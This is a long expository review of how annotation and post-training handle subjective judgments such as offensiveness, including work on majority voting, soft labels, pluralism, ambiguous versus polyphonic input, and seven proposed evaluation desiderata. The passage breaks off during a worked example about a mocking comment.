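# Evaluating whether language models represent minority and multiple perspectives on subjective judgments

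## One correct label, and why it fails for subjective judgments

A subjective judgment is one for which more than one answer can be valid. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many content filters, constantly judge such things as whether a post is offensive, whether a joke is funny, or whether a city should close a street to cars. Developers have mostly trained and tested these models as if every question had one right answer. Since the early 2010s, a growing number of researchers have objected that this practice hides minority views, and they have looked for ways to build and evaluate models that preserve multiple views. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) propose seven properties that a model should have when it handles subjective input, and find that published evaluations still neglect some of them.

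### What a majority vote discards

Suppose ten annotators, people who label or rate texts for a dataset, read the same online comment. Six mark it "offensive" and four "not offensive". The usual next step is aggregation, which turns the ten labels into one, most often by majority vote. The result, "offensive", becomes the gold label, the single answer that developers treat as correct when they train a model and when they grade it.

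This step discards the size of the majority. A second comment that all ten annotators found offensive gets the same gold label, so a model trained on both comments cannot learn that people split over one of them. In grading, a model that answers "not offensive" is marked wrong on both comments, even though four in ten readers would agree with it on the first.

Majority voting also hides which annotators were outvoted. If the same four people out of ten are in the minority on each of a hundred comments, the gold labels never match their judgments, even though they make up 40 percent of the group. Real datasets show milder versions of this. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes an emotion-recognition study in which annotators agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. Agreement was higher when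 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, but no expert matched the majority in more than 89 percent of cases. Some groups may also be outvoted more often than others. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, which found that aggregated labels agree disproportionately often with white annotators.

Ten people are also a small sample. If a population splits evenly over whether a comment is offensive, a random sample of ten will still produce six or more votes for "offensive" about 38 percent of the time, and the gold label will then record a majority that does not exist in the population.

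Aggregation is still useful because annotators misread texts and lose concentration, and a vote filters out some of the resulting errors. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25 percent of the time across four tasks. When annotators split six to four, some of the votes on either side may therefore be mistakes.

For many questions, it is sensible to assume a single correct answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as an example, and "Is this comment toxic?" as a question where the assumption often fails. The two kinds of question are not always easy to separate. Fleisig and colleagues mention an image-labelling study in which people disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

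The simplest fix is to keep the share of annotators who chose each label. A soft label records the example comment as 0.6 "offensive" and 0.4 "not offensive". If *q* is the probability that the model gives to "offensive", the standard training penalty with the gold label is −log *q*. This penalty keeps shrinking until *q* reaches 1, so training pushes the model toward certainty. With the soft label, the penalty is −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.6, so training pushes the model toward the annotators' split.

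A soft label still doesn't show which annotators chose which label. Two comments can both split annotators 6 to 4 with different people in the minority, and only each annotator's own labels show this difference. This is why Plank urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels, along with background information about the annotators where they can do so responsibly.

### From noise to perspectives

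Researchers have questioned the idea of a single correct label since at least 2011, when Ovesdotter Alm suggested that for subjective tasks, where no real ground truth exists, "acceptable" may be a more useful notion than "right" or "wrong". Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, disputed seven "myths" of annotation, among them that each example has one correct reading and that disagreement is bad. For evidence, they asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms, a task that looks far more objective than judging offensiveness. When a sentence plainly called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose the same relation. When a sentence said that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that DDT was used against the insects carrying typhus, the workers disagreed, because the sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the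 disease. Aroyo and Welty called such disagreement "not noise but signal", meaning that it carries information about the sentence.

For each sentence, Aroyo and Welty recorded how many workers chose each possible answer, an early form of soft label. When they varied the number of workers per sentence, the overall pattern of answers was still changing at ten workers and settled at about 15, though they expected this number to depend on the task.

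In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) extended the argument from collecting data to evaluating models. They observed that researchers had begun to train models on disagreement but still scored them against a single gold label. They argued that removing disagreement from a test set might raise scores but hides the nature of the task, and recommended comparing a model's probability distribution over labels with the distribution of human labels.

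Much of the field now uses Plank's term "human label variation" for differences between annotators' labels that reflect plausible readings or views rather than mistakes. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the views cannot all hold. The paper groups existing methods by how they handle this variation. Some resolve it by voting or by dropping the items on which people differ, while others embrace it by learning from the separate labels or by adding them to the gold label as extra information.

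The second attitude is called perspectivism, an approach in language technology that keeps and models differing human judgments. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivists collect labels from many people but may still reduce them to one, so a careful vote among our ten annotators would count as weak perspectivism. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training and testing.

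Later definitions of the strong form differ slightly. In their survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) require only that the separate labels be used in training or testing. Khurana and colleagues also require the model's output to include several perspectives. A filter trained on all ten labels that outputs only "offensive" would meet the first definition but not the second. For a chatbot, the second definition is more demanding and more relevant because users never see the training data.

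Researchers who study disagreement directly have moved quite far from treating it as noise. Xu and Jurgens organise more than 110 works and trace a shift towards models that predict the disagreement itself. Ordinary practice has changed less. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the habit of treating disagreement as noise persists. It also describes a newer arrangement in which a model proposes the label and a person only checks it. People tend to confirm a plausible suggestion, so variation can disappear before anyone counts the labels. The review is a thematic reading of the literature, so it is better suited to describing such practices than to measuring how common they are.

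Evaluation has been especially slow to change. In 2022 Plank found that most papers introducing methods for learning from variation still scored them against gold labels. Fleisig and colleagues made the same criticism two years later, explaining that a model typically produces one output and researchers can judge that output only by its similarity to the aggregated label.

### Why chat models drift toward one view

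Chatbots also learn from something like a vote, though usually not from "offensive" and "not offensive" labels. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers give it further training, called post-training, to make it helpful and safe. One common stage is preference training, in which human raters compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers then adjust the model to produce the kind of answer raters prefer, with a penalty that limits how far it moves from its starting point. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

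Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this procedure does to a split among raters. Let *p* be the share who prefer answer A to answer B, and let β be the weight of the penalty. RLHF first converts the raters' choices into a reward, and the reward gap between the two answers comes out as log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The best policy under the penalty then multiplies the model's original odds by e raised to the gap divided by β. The result is:

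new odds of A over B = original odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to the 10th power or higher. If a model starts out neutral between the two answers and the raters again split 6 to 4, β = 0.1 turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into about 58 to 1, and the model gives the majority's answer 98 percent of the time. With an 80-to-20 split, the example in the paper, the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time at the same β. The model would reproduce the raters' split only at β = 1.

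The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which a real training run may not reach. The amplification is also not always harmful. Raters in one widely used preference dataset disagree 37 percent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. Favouring the majority reduces such error, just as a vote does. But the procedure treats a considered minority view the same way as a careless click.

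Supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, can also narrow a model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through each training stage, sampling 16 answers per prompt and measuring how far apart they were in meaning. In the "Think" version, supervised fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the original diversity, and the preference training that followed (DPO) removed a further 4 percent. In the "Instruct" version, whose examples came from a wider mix of sources, the figures were 38 and 23 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version started from the already fine-tuned Think model, but it suggests that a narrow set of examples can cause much of the loss by itself.

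Answers that sound similar may take different sides. On a set of contested value questions, the Think version lost 78 percent of its diversity, but an automatic classifier found that its answers contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several stances or incoherence.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A model that should represent more than one view needs a rule for handling them. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates three aims that are often all called "pluralism". Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the city should expand its car-free streets, and a survey has found 55 percent of residents in favour, 30 percent against, and 15 percent in favour only if bus service improves first.

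Under **Overton pluralism**, a single response sets out the range of reasonable answers, and a fully pluralistic response covers all of them. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The chatbot would explain that supporters expect cleaner air and safer walking, that opponents worry about deliveries and about people who cannot walk far, and that some residents would agree once the buses run more often. But somebody has to decide where the window ends, and if they draw it badly, the response will present a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one.

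**Distributional pluralism** means the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Over a hundred conversations, about 55 replies would favour the plan, 30 would oppose it, and 15 would say it depends on the buses. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It works poorly for the resident, because someone who asks once sees only one view, and about 30 percent of people asking would read only the case against the plan. It also requires choosing a population, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users all over the world.

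Sorensen and colleagues tested this second kind by comparing models' answers, before and after post-training, with real survey answers. After post-training, nearly all the models were further from the distribution of human answers. For Gemma 7B and respondents in the United States, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results show how the concern arose but are weak evidence about current systems.

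**Steerable pluralism** means that a model faithfully adopts a view, value or group perspective on request. For example, a chatbot discussing car-free streets would argue as a shopkeeper who depends on van deliveries, or put children's safety first, if told to. The model may caricature a group, such as by assuming that all shopkeepers oppose car-free streets when many like them. Developers must also decide which perspectives a user may ask for.

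A model's narrow default may do little harm if users can override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether users can still do so after one-sided training. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable courses of action, each reflecting one end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism, and always favoured the same end. At first, the models followed instructions to answer from either end. As training continued, they chose the favoured end by default, and then increasingly chose it even when told to answer from the other. Their ability to follow these instructions also declined when they answered in their own words, but later in training.

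The experiment used a purer one-sided signal than commercial developers do, so it shows a mechanism, not the state of any deployed chatbot. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which action matched the opposing value; less often, it could identify the action but still did not comply. Briefly training Llama-3.1 further on that recognition task alone raised steerability from near zero to over 90 percent and left the default largely in place. Part of the gain may be due to the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts.

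## Three reasons judgments diverge: missing context, differing perspectives, error

If six of ten annotators label a comment offensive and four don't, the soft label is 0.6 and 0.4 whatever caused the split. The annotators may have lacked context, so four took the comment for a joke between friends and six took it for a stranger's attack. Or all ten may have understood it the same way, but four are harder to offend. Or a few may have clicked the wrong button. If a chatbot can't tell whether a comment is a joke, it should ask who wrote it. If people differ in how easily they take offence, it should describe their views, and it should ignore misclicks.

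### Task, text and annotator

Aroyo and Welty place the sources of disagreement on a "triangle of reference", an older diagram of how people interpret signs. Its corners are the sign (in annotation, the text), the thing the sign refers to (the available labels), and the person interpreting it (the annotator). Khurana and colleagues derive three sources of disagreement from the triangle: an imprecise task, an unclear input, and differences among annotators.

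Annotators can disagree because a task's instructions leave a choice open. Khurana and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", where the city's name stands for a government. An annotator who must label "Berlin" as either a location or an organisation may understand the sentence perfectly and still not know which label to choose. Aroyo and Welty found the same problem with medical texts. Their labels included "cause", for strict causation, and "side effect", for a possible result of taking a drug. Workers split between the two on a sentence about patients who showed signs of a disease after receiving a contrast agent, because ordinary sentences rarely make that distinction clear.

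The framing of a question can change the answers. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Annotators were less willing to report a violation than the features that constituted one, possibly because a violation has consequences for someone.

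Annotators sometimes disagree because the input lacks information they need and they fill the gap differently. Other times they understand the text in the same way but judge it differently because of their background, experience or emotional state.

Researchers distinguish between these sources in different ways. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts missing context as a flaw in annotation design, alongside unclear guidelines, and uses "ambiguity" only for the text itself. This makes sense because an online comment originally had an author, a thread and an audience, and it often lacks context only because someone copied it into a spreadsheet without them. The sources also interact. Xu and Jurgens point out that people from different groups may resolve the same ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways.

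### Ambiguous and polyphonic input

An imprecise task affects a whole dataset, whereas a deployed model has to deal with one input at a time. For single inputs, Khurana and colleagues propose two dimensions. An input is ambiguous if it can be read in several ways because information needed to judge it is missing. It is polyphonic if several valid judgments of it coexist, even where its meaning is clear, and monophonic if there is only one valid judgment. An input can be ambiguous without being polyphonic, and the reverse, which gives four combinations. Their examples come from hate speech detection:

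| | One valid judgment | Several valid judgments |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning clear** | "Exclude those \*\*\* from society": answer directly | "I hate boomers": set out the perspectives |
| **Information missing** | "I will take this b\*tch out": clarify | "Wow, they are such a great community": do both |

In the sentence "I will take this b\*tch out", the noun could refer to a woman or a dog, and "take out" could mean to walk, date or kill. Learning that the speaker is a dog owner holding a lead would resolve any disagreement about the sentence. The model should therefore identify the possible readings or ask which one applies. Replying that some people find the sentence hateful and others do not would be misleading, because it presents missing information as a difference in values.

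A clarifying question would not settle whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech. Readers already understand that the speaker dislikes the generation born after the Second World War, but they disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. Khurana and colleagues want a model to recognise which aspect of such an input divides people and why, such as whether opinions vary with age or culture. They add that some differences are purely individual, so a model should not attribute every view to a demographic group.

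"Wow, they are such a great community" could be sincere praise or sarcasm. If it is sarcastic, people may still disagree about how serious the insult is. A good response would establish which reading applies, or lay out both, and describe the range of opinion on the sarcastic one. The sincere reading doesn't need that range, so polyphony can apply to one reading of a sentence but not another.

Khurana and colleagues regard "Exclude those \*\*\* from society" as overt hate speech that leaves no room for subjective interpretation. They describe monophonic input partly as input that people judge unanimously and partly as input for which only one belief is valid. An input can meet one criterion without meeting the other. Ten annotators with similar backgrounds may all agree on a question that divides the wider public, and a single inattentive annotator can prevent unanimity on an open call for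 exclusion. Validity is the better criterion, but it is much harder to observe than agreement.

### Whether more facts would settle it

One way to distinguish ambiguous input from polyphonic input is to ask whether readers would still disagree if they all knew who wrote the text, to whom, in reply to what, and with what intention. The input is ambiguous if these facts would end the disagreement, polyphonic if they would leave it unchanged, and both if they would remove only part of it.

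Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, compared people's judgments of ambiguous sentences with their judgments of clarified versions. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Nine crowd workers judged each pair. When the first sentence was "John and Anna are married" and the second was "John and Anna are not a couple", four workers saw a contradiction and five chose "neither". When the researchers changed the first sentence to say that the two are married "to each other", all nine saw a contradiction. When they changed it to say that the two are "both married", seven chose "neither" and two thought the second sentence followed.

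To measure agreement over all the ambiguous pairs, Liu and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.12 for the original sentences and 0.67 for the rewritten ones. On average, 93.7 percent of the workers accepted every true reading of a sentence as possible, so most of those who had chosen different labels did not hold incompatible views. But linguists had selected these sentences for their ambiguity, so the experiment cannot measure how much of the disagreement in an ordinary dataset comes from missing information.

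Other disagreements persist when context is added, even in the same task. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that people's judgments often continued to differ with more ratings and varying amounts of context. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding, because they supplied the exact fact each label depended on, which a longer passage may not contain.

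Reclaimed slurs are a harder case. Members of a group sometimes express pride or friendship with a word that others have used against them, so the same sentence can be affectionate from one speaker and abusive from another. Khurana and colleagues use such slurs to illustrate missing context, since the reader needs to know who is speaking. If missing context were the only cause of disagreement, telling readers the speaker's group should lead them to agree.

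One experiment suggests that whether a post is judged harmful depends largely on who wrote it. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built short posts from 109 templates based on tweets by non-binary users, inserting different LGBTQ+ slurs into each. Two of six gender-queer annotators judged each post. They considered 15.5 percent of posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4 percent if the author did not. Agreement was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for others.

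Two features of the study may exaggerate the effect of the speaker's identity. The annotators followed a written definition of harm in which most criteria applied only to authors outside the group, so the instructions produced part of the gap. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 items on which one annotator answered "harmful" and the other "not harmful".

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement without such a definition. They recruited 21 people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, mostly through networks for AI researchers. Each person labelled 100 posts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first supposing that its author belonged to the community and then that the author did not. Agreement was measured with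 Krippendorff's alpha, which also equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It never exceeded 0.25 for any slur under either assumption.

Only six to nine people labelled each set of posts, and chance-corrected agreement scores can be low even when most labels match, if nearly everyone chooses the same label. This may explain the slightly negative score for posts with the n-word by an author outside the group. Still, the low scores across all three communities suggest that knowing the author's identity does not eliminate disagreement. In interviews, annotators linked their judgments to their own history with the word. A post with a reclaimed slur and an unknown author therefore seems to be both ambiguous and polyphonic, and a model that only requests the author's identity would leave the differences in perspective unaddressed.

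The annotators in this study could not see the thread or the author's profile, and more information might have brought their judgments closer together. Some also lacked background knowledge that others had. One post mocked women who "want a lemonade moment". One annotator connected it with Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another found it meaningless, and they labelled its context in opposite ways. A dataset's creators may not notice that some readers lack this knowledge if they understand the reference themselves.

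Disagreement about sarcasm can look like a difference of perspective when it is partly due to missing context. Chance and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues, who found that people in different countries labelled posts differently, partly because they interpreted sarcasm differently. Culture shapes these interpretations, but the annotators are guessing what the writer meant, and much of their disagreement would end if the writer could tell them. The test correctly treats that part of the disagreement as ambiguity, even though it correlates with the annotators' backgrounds. A demographic pattern in the labels is therefore not enough to show that an input is polyphonic.

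### Whether a stricter definition would settle it

The test counts only facts about the text, but a more precise definition of hate speech would also end the disagreement over "I hate boomers." Suppose the instructions list age among the protected characteristics and count any expression of hatred toward a protected group as hate speech. The sentence then qualifies, and an annotator who answers "not hateful" has misapplied the rule. If clearer guidelines can settle the disagreement, polyphony may be no different from imprecision in the task.

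*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence for judging this objection and distinguishes two kinds of annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view set out in the guidelines. A sociologist studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a platform's content policy needs prescriptive ones.

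To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues gave three groups of 20 annotators 200 Twitter posts that had each split an earlier set of annotators two to one. The first group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The second group judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech; they received detailed guidelines and were asked to set their own feelings aside. A control group answered the second group's question with only a short definition: a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, "e.g., women", or its members for belonging to it.

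| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The raw percentages overstate the agreement in the first and last rows. Where kappa is 0.20 and raw agreement is 73.9 percent, chance alone would have produced about 67 percent agreement, because annotators used one of the two labels much more often. With detailed guidelines, agreement was far above chance, even on posts chosen because they were divisive. So the objection is right that instructions can remove most disagreement.

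A brief definition had no such effect. The control group agreed no more than the people who gave their own opinions, and the posts that divided them were not systematically different. This is understandable because the short definition leaves annotators to decide, for example, whether "I hate boomers" is abusive and whether a generation is a protected group. This pattern may also help explain the conflicting results on reclaimed slurs, since Dorn and colleagues supplied a detailed definition while Chance and colleagues asked people what they would want. However, the two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

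Detailed guidelines, however, produce high agreement about whether a sentence breaks a rule, which is a different question from whether it is harmful. An annotator can accept that "I hate boomers" breaks a rule protecting age groups and still consider it harmless. Another platform could leave age off its list of protected groups, train its annotators equally well, and get the opposite label just as consistently. No additional fact about the sentence would show which platform had chosen correctly. The disagreement is then among the people who write the rules rather than among the annotators, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the rule writers may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised groups have no part in the writing.

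Guidelines can lead annotators to agree on an answer they do not believe. Aroyo and Welty describe a project whose rules treated geographical relations as permanent. For a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital", annotators had to record that she was located in the capital, although one clear reading is that she had left. In Aroyo and Welty's experience, increasingly precise guidelines eliminated disagreement without improving the quality of the labels. That conclusion does not hold when, for example, a company has already chosen a policy and needs labels that follow it closely.

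Even detailed guidelines leave some room for judgment. Röttger and colleagues note that Facebook's moderators worked with about 300 pages of guidelines, and that extensive legal definitions of hate speech are still open to interpretation. When the guidelines don't settle a case, annotators rely on their own views, and the finished dataset usually doesn't show where this happened. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that in most prescriptive projects annotators never record which guideline they applied to each item. Such a record would make it possible to separate the labels determined by a guideline from those that depended on the annotator's own judgment.

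Despite this objection, a text can still be polyphonic, but only in relation to a question. Xu and Jurgens similarly observe that a text can be clear under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another. If a moderator pastes a forum's rules into a chatbot and asks whether "I hate boomers" breaks them, there may well be one correct answer. If a user asks instead whether the sentence is offensive, there are no agreed rules to apply, and a chatbot that applies its developer's policy without saying so answers a different question.

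Many existing datasets do not make clear whether annotators were supposed to give their own opinions or apply set rules. Röttger and colleagues looked at 11 English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse and could not clearly assign two of them to either approach. One of the two gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but phrases such as "uses a problematic hashtag" invite personal opinion. Disagreement in such a dataset is hard to interpret because a dissenting annotator may hold a different view or may have misapplied a rule.

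### When a dissenting label is a mistake

Missing context and differing perspectives can both lead people to choose labels they would defend. An error is a label that does not answer the question asked, because the annotator misread the text, misunderstood the instructions or stopped paying attention. The annotator would normally want to change the label after seeing the mistake. Someone who understood "I hate boomers" and does not consider it hate speech has not made an error.

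In a prescriptive annotation project, disagreement means that either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. In a descriptive project, as Röttger and colleagues acknowledge, disagreement may reflect a genuine difference in beliefs or a mistake, and measures such as kappa cannot separate the two. A kappa of 0.20 could come from thoughtful annotators with varied opinions or from inattentive ones clicking at random.

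A pattern in an annotator's disagreements with the majority suggests a differing perspective rather than error. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. For example, an annotator who always objects to mockery of religion but never to swearing is probably expressing a view, while one who objects to half the posts with no discernible pattern is probably not concentrating.

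But mistakes can also be systematic. Aroyo and Welty asked medical experts and crowd workers which relation a sentence expressed between haemophilia and a joint disease that haemophilia causes. The sentence said only that a physician had been the first to identify a relationship between the two. The experts marked "causes" because they knew it to be true, while the crowd workers read the sentence more literally and did not. The experts' answers were consistent and well informed, but wrong for a task about what the sentence expressed. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Miceli and Posada in which Venezuelan workers made "errors" in labelling images because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. The labels were wrong by the client's English categories but may have been correct in Spanish.

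Quality control can also remove valid dissent. Aroyo and Welty compare each worker's labels with everyone else's, after excluding the least clear sentences so that workers aren't penalized for getting a difficult batch. They count a worker as low quality only if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't agree with any other individual. They report that these measures are more than 90 percent effective at finding poor workers. The second condition protects a minority of three or four people who see things alike, but not someone who is the only member of their community in the pool, because their labels may resemble nobody else's.

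Fleisig and colleagues trace part of the problem to the word "bias". In statistics, an annotator is biased if their labels lie far from the true value, so a project that treats the average label as the truth will count anyone who consistently disagrees with it as biased. In everyday speech, "biased" means prejudiced. An annotator from the community under discussion may differ from the average because they know more than the others, and in that case the average may be the prejudiced judgment. Fleisig and colleagues cite interviews by Kapania and colleagues in which machine-learning practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from noise. Finding out whether models or improved datasets can make that distinction requires experiments and some idea of what makes a minority opinion valid.

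### What makes a minority judgment valid

Philosophers have debated a similar question under the name "faultless disagreement". *Faultless disagreement*, Kölbel's paper for a 2003 meeting of the Aristotelian Society, defines it as a case where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In the paper's example, Olivia believes that Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity believes the opposite. Many people feel that both could be blameless, though few would feel the same about two diners who reach different totals for a restaurant bill.

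The idea is hard to defend because if Matisse really is better, Felicity believes something false, which seems to be a mistake. Contextualists respond that each person is speaking about their own standards. Olivia means that Matisse is better by hers, and Felicity means that Picasso is better by hers. Both can then be right, but they no longer contradict each other, so it becomes unclear what they disagree about. Relativists hold that Olivia and Felicity do dispute a single claim, but that its truth varies with the standards of the person assessing it. The linguist Peter Lasersohn developed a theory of this kind for words such as "fun" and "tasty", in which a sentence is true or false only relative to a judge.

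Another approach separates being wrong from being at fault. In *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, Davis discusses the philosopher Crispin Wright's former view that two people can have all the relevant information, use the same standards and reason without fault, yet still disagree, even though only one of them is right. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues similarly that even moral realists, who believe in moral facts, can accept faultless disagreement if "faultless" describes how people form their beliefs.

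This last approach suits hate speech better than an analogy with taste. Someone who calls a post hateful usually means more than that they dislike it, and expects others to have reason to agree. A developer can keep minority labels without accepting relativism, on the more modest ground that careful people reach different conclusions and nobody has a neutral way to show who is right. Khurana and colleagues sound closer to relativism when they define subjectivity as the existence of several valid ground truths.

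The same point limits the working test. If readers with all the facts still disagree, this shows only that missing facts did not cause the disagreement. Some answers may still be more correct than others, so "valid" has to mean something like "reasonable", which is a weaker claim than "true".

A dissenting label in a dataset can reasonably be counted as valid if the annotator understood the text and the question, knew the facts the answer depends on, and applied a standard that the question allows and that they would also apply to similar cases. A label can meet these conditions however few people share the judgment, though that number may matter when a developer decides how much space to give a rare view in an answer. Suppose that four of ten annotators mark "I hate boomers" as "not hateful" when the project has asked for their own opinions. One pressed the wrong key, and another wrongly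 believed that the instructions covered only slurs. The other two think that insulting a generation is rude but not hateful, and they say the same about insults to the young. Only these last two labels are valid, but the dataset records all four identically, so telling them apart would require the annotators' reasons or a second round of labelling.

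## Seven properties proposed for models that handle subjective judgments

Khurana and colleagues turn the distinctions between kinds of subjective input into seven requirements, which they call desiderata and number D1 to D7. They address these mainly to people who evaluate models.

### Why accuracy is not enough

They start from the claim that some inputs have several valid judgments. People disagree for different reasons, and the right response to a disagreement depends on the reason for it. A model that ignores this and gives one answer tends to give the dominant group's answer, so its users may never learn that a minority disagrees. Developers who want to prevent this need to evaluate more than accuracy, the share of answers that match a gold label, because accuracy doesn't detect the problem.

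The last step is convincing. Suppose each of 100 comments offends 60 percent of readers. One model calls every comment offensive with complete certainty, while another gives "offensive" a probability of 60 percent each time. Both score 100 percent against the majority label, but only the second model's probabilities match the split among readers.

The step about minorities depends more on what a developer wants. Khurana and colleagues derive the properties from ideals for how a model should serve its users, without first surveying users or measuring which failures do the most damage. Someone with other aims could agree that judgments vary and still want a shorter list. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A model that estimates public opinion should match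 the actual share of people who hold each view, but a tool for public debate might deliberately give neglected arguments more room, and developers cannot decide which to build from facts about annotators alone.

### Three ideals and seven desiderata

Khurana and colleagues want a model to represent everyone, to do so for the right reasons, and to keep doing so in the real world. They break these ideals down as follows:

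| | Desideratum | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Recognise when | Tell whether an input is subjective, or how subjective it is |
| D2 | Recognise which type | Tell whether the input is ambiguous, polyphonic or both |
| D3 | Recognise why | Identify the missing information, or the aspect of the input that divides people |
| D4 | Predict | Predict accurately how people judge the input |
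| D5 | Calibrate | Give each judgment a weight that matches how often people hold it |
| D6 | Represent | Represent all perspectives, including those of minorities |
| D7 | Express | Convey the subjectivity to users without harming their experience |

The three kinds of recognition (D1 to D3) serve the ideal of right reasons. Prediction, calibration and representation (D4 to D6) serve the ideal of representing everyone, and expression (D7) communicates the result to the user. Generalising to the real world has no row of its own because it works better as a condition on every test, which should include texts and people that were not in the training data.

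This condition can reverse a verdict. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 147,000 labels from 2,614 annotators, who had rated texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding each annotator's ID number to the input greatly improved the model's predictions of how annotators seen in training would judge new texts. For new annotators, neither an ID nor their age, gender, race and education meaningfully improved predictions over the text alone. An evaluator who tested only with familiar annotators would conclude that the model was good at prediction (D4), but most users of a deployed chatbot are people whose labels it has never seen.

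### One comment, seven steps

*A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing* (Schmidt and Wiegand, 2017) includes the sentence "Kermit the frog called and he wants his voice back" among its examples of hate speech that software would struggle to detect. The writer ridicules a woman's voice without describing it, so readers must infer the insult from the comparison. Suppose a volunteer moderator pastes only this sentence into a chatbot and asks whether it is hateful. Without forum rules to apply, the chatbot has to use judgment.

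To pass D1, the chatbot must recognise that reasonable readers could answer differently. It fails if it treats the sentence as plainly a harmless joke about a puppet. A chatbot that treats every input as subjective also fails, but evaluators will notice this only if they include some monophonic inputs, such as an open call for violence.

D2 requires the chatbot to recognise that the sentence is both ambiguous and polyphonic. The writer may be teasing a friend with a sore throat or mocking a woman who has just given a speech. If the chatbot detects only the ambiguity, it will ask who the target is and, on learning that she was a stranger, give a single verdict, even though readers may still disagree. If it detects only the polyphony, it will report a difference of opinion when some readers are just picturing the friend.

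D3 is more specific. The chatbot should identify the missing context, which is whose voice it was and how the two people know each other. It should also identify what would still divide readers who had that context, which is probably whether the writer is mocking the woman *as a woman*. Schmidt and Wiegand define hate speech as disparaging people for characteristics such as race, gender or religion, but their list ends with "other characteristic", so it is debatable whether the definition covers mocking a voice. The chatbot would fail D3 if it correctly predicted that readers would disagree but attributed the disagreement to "frog" being a slur for French people.

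For the other steps, suppose researchers tell 100 readers that a stranger posted the comment under a video of a woman's speech. Thirty readers call it hateful, 50 call it rude but not hateful, and 20 call it harmless.

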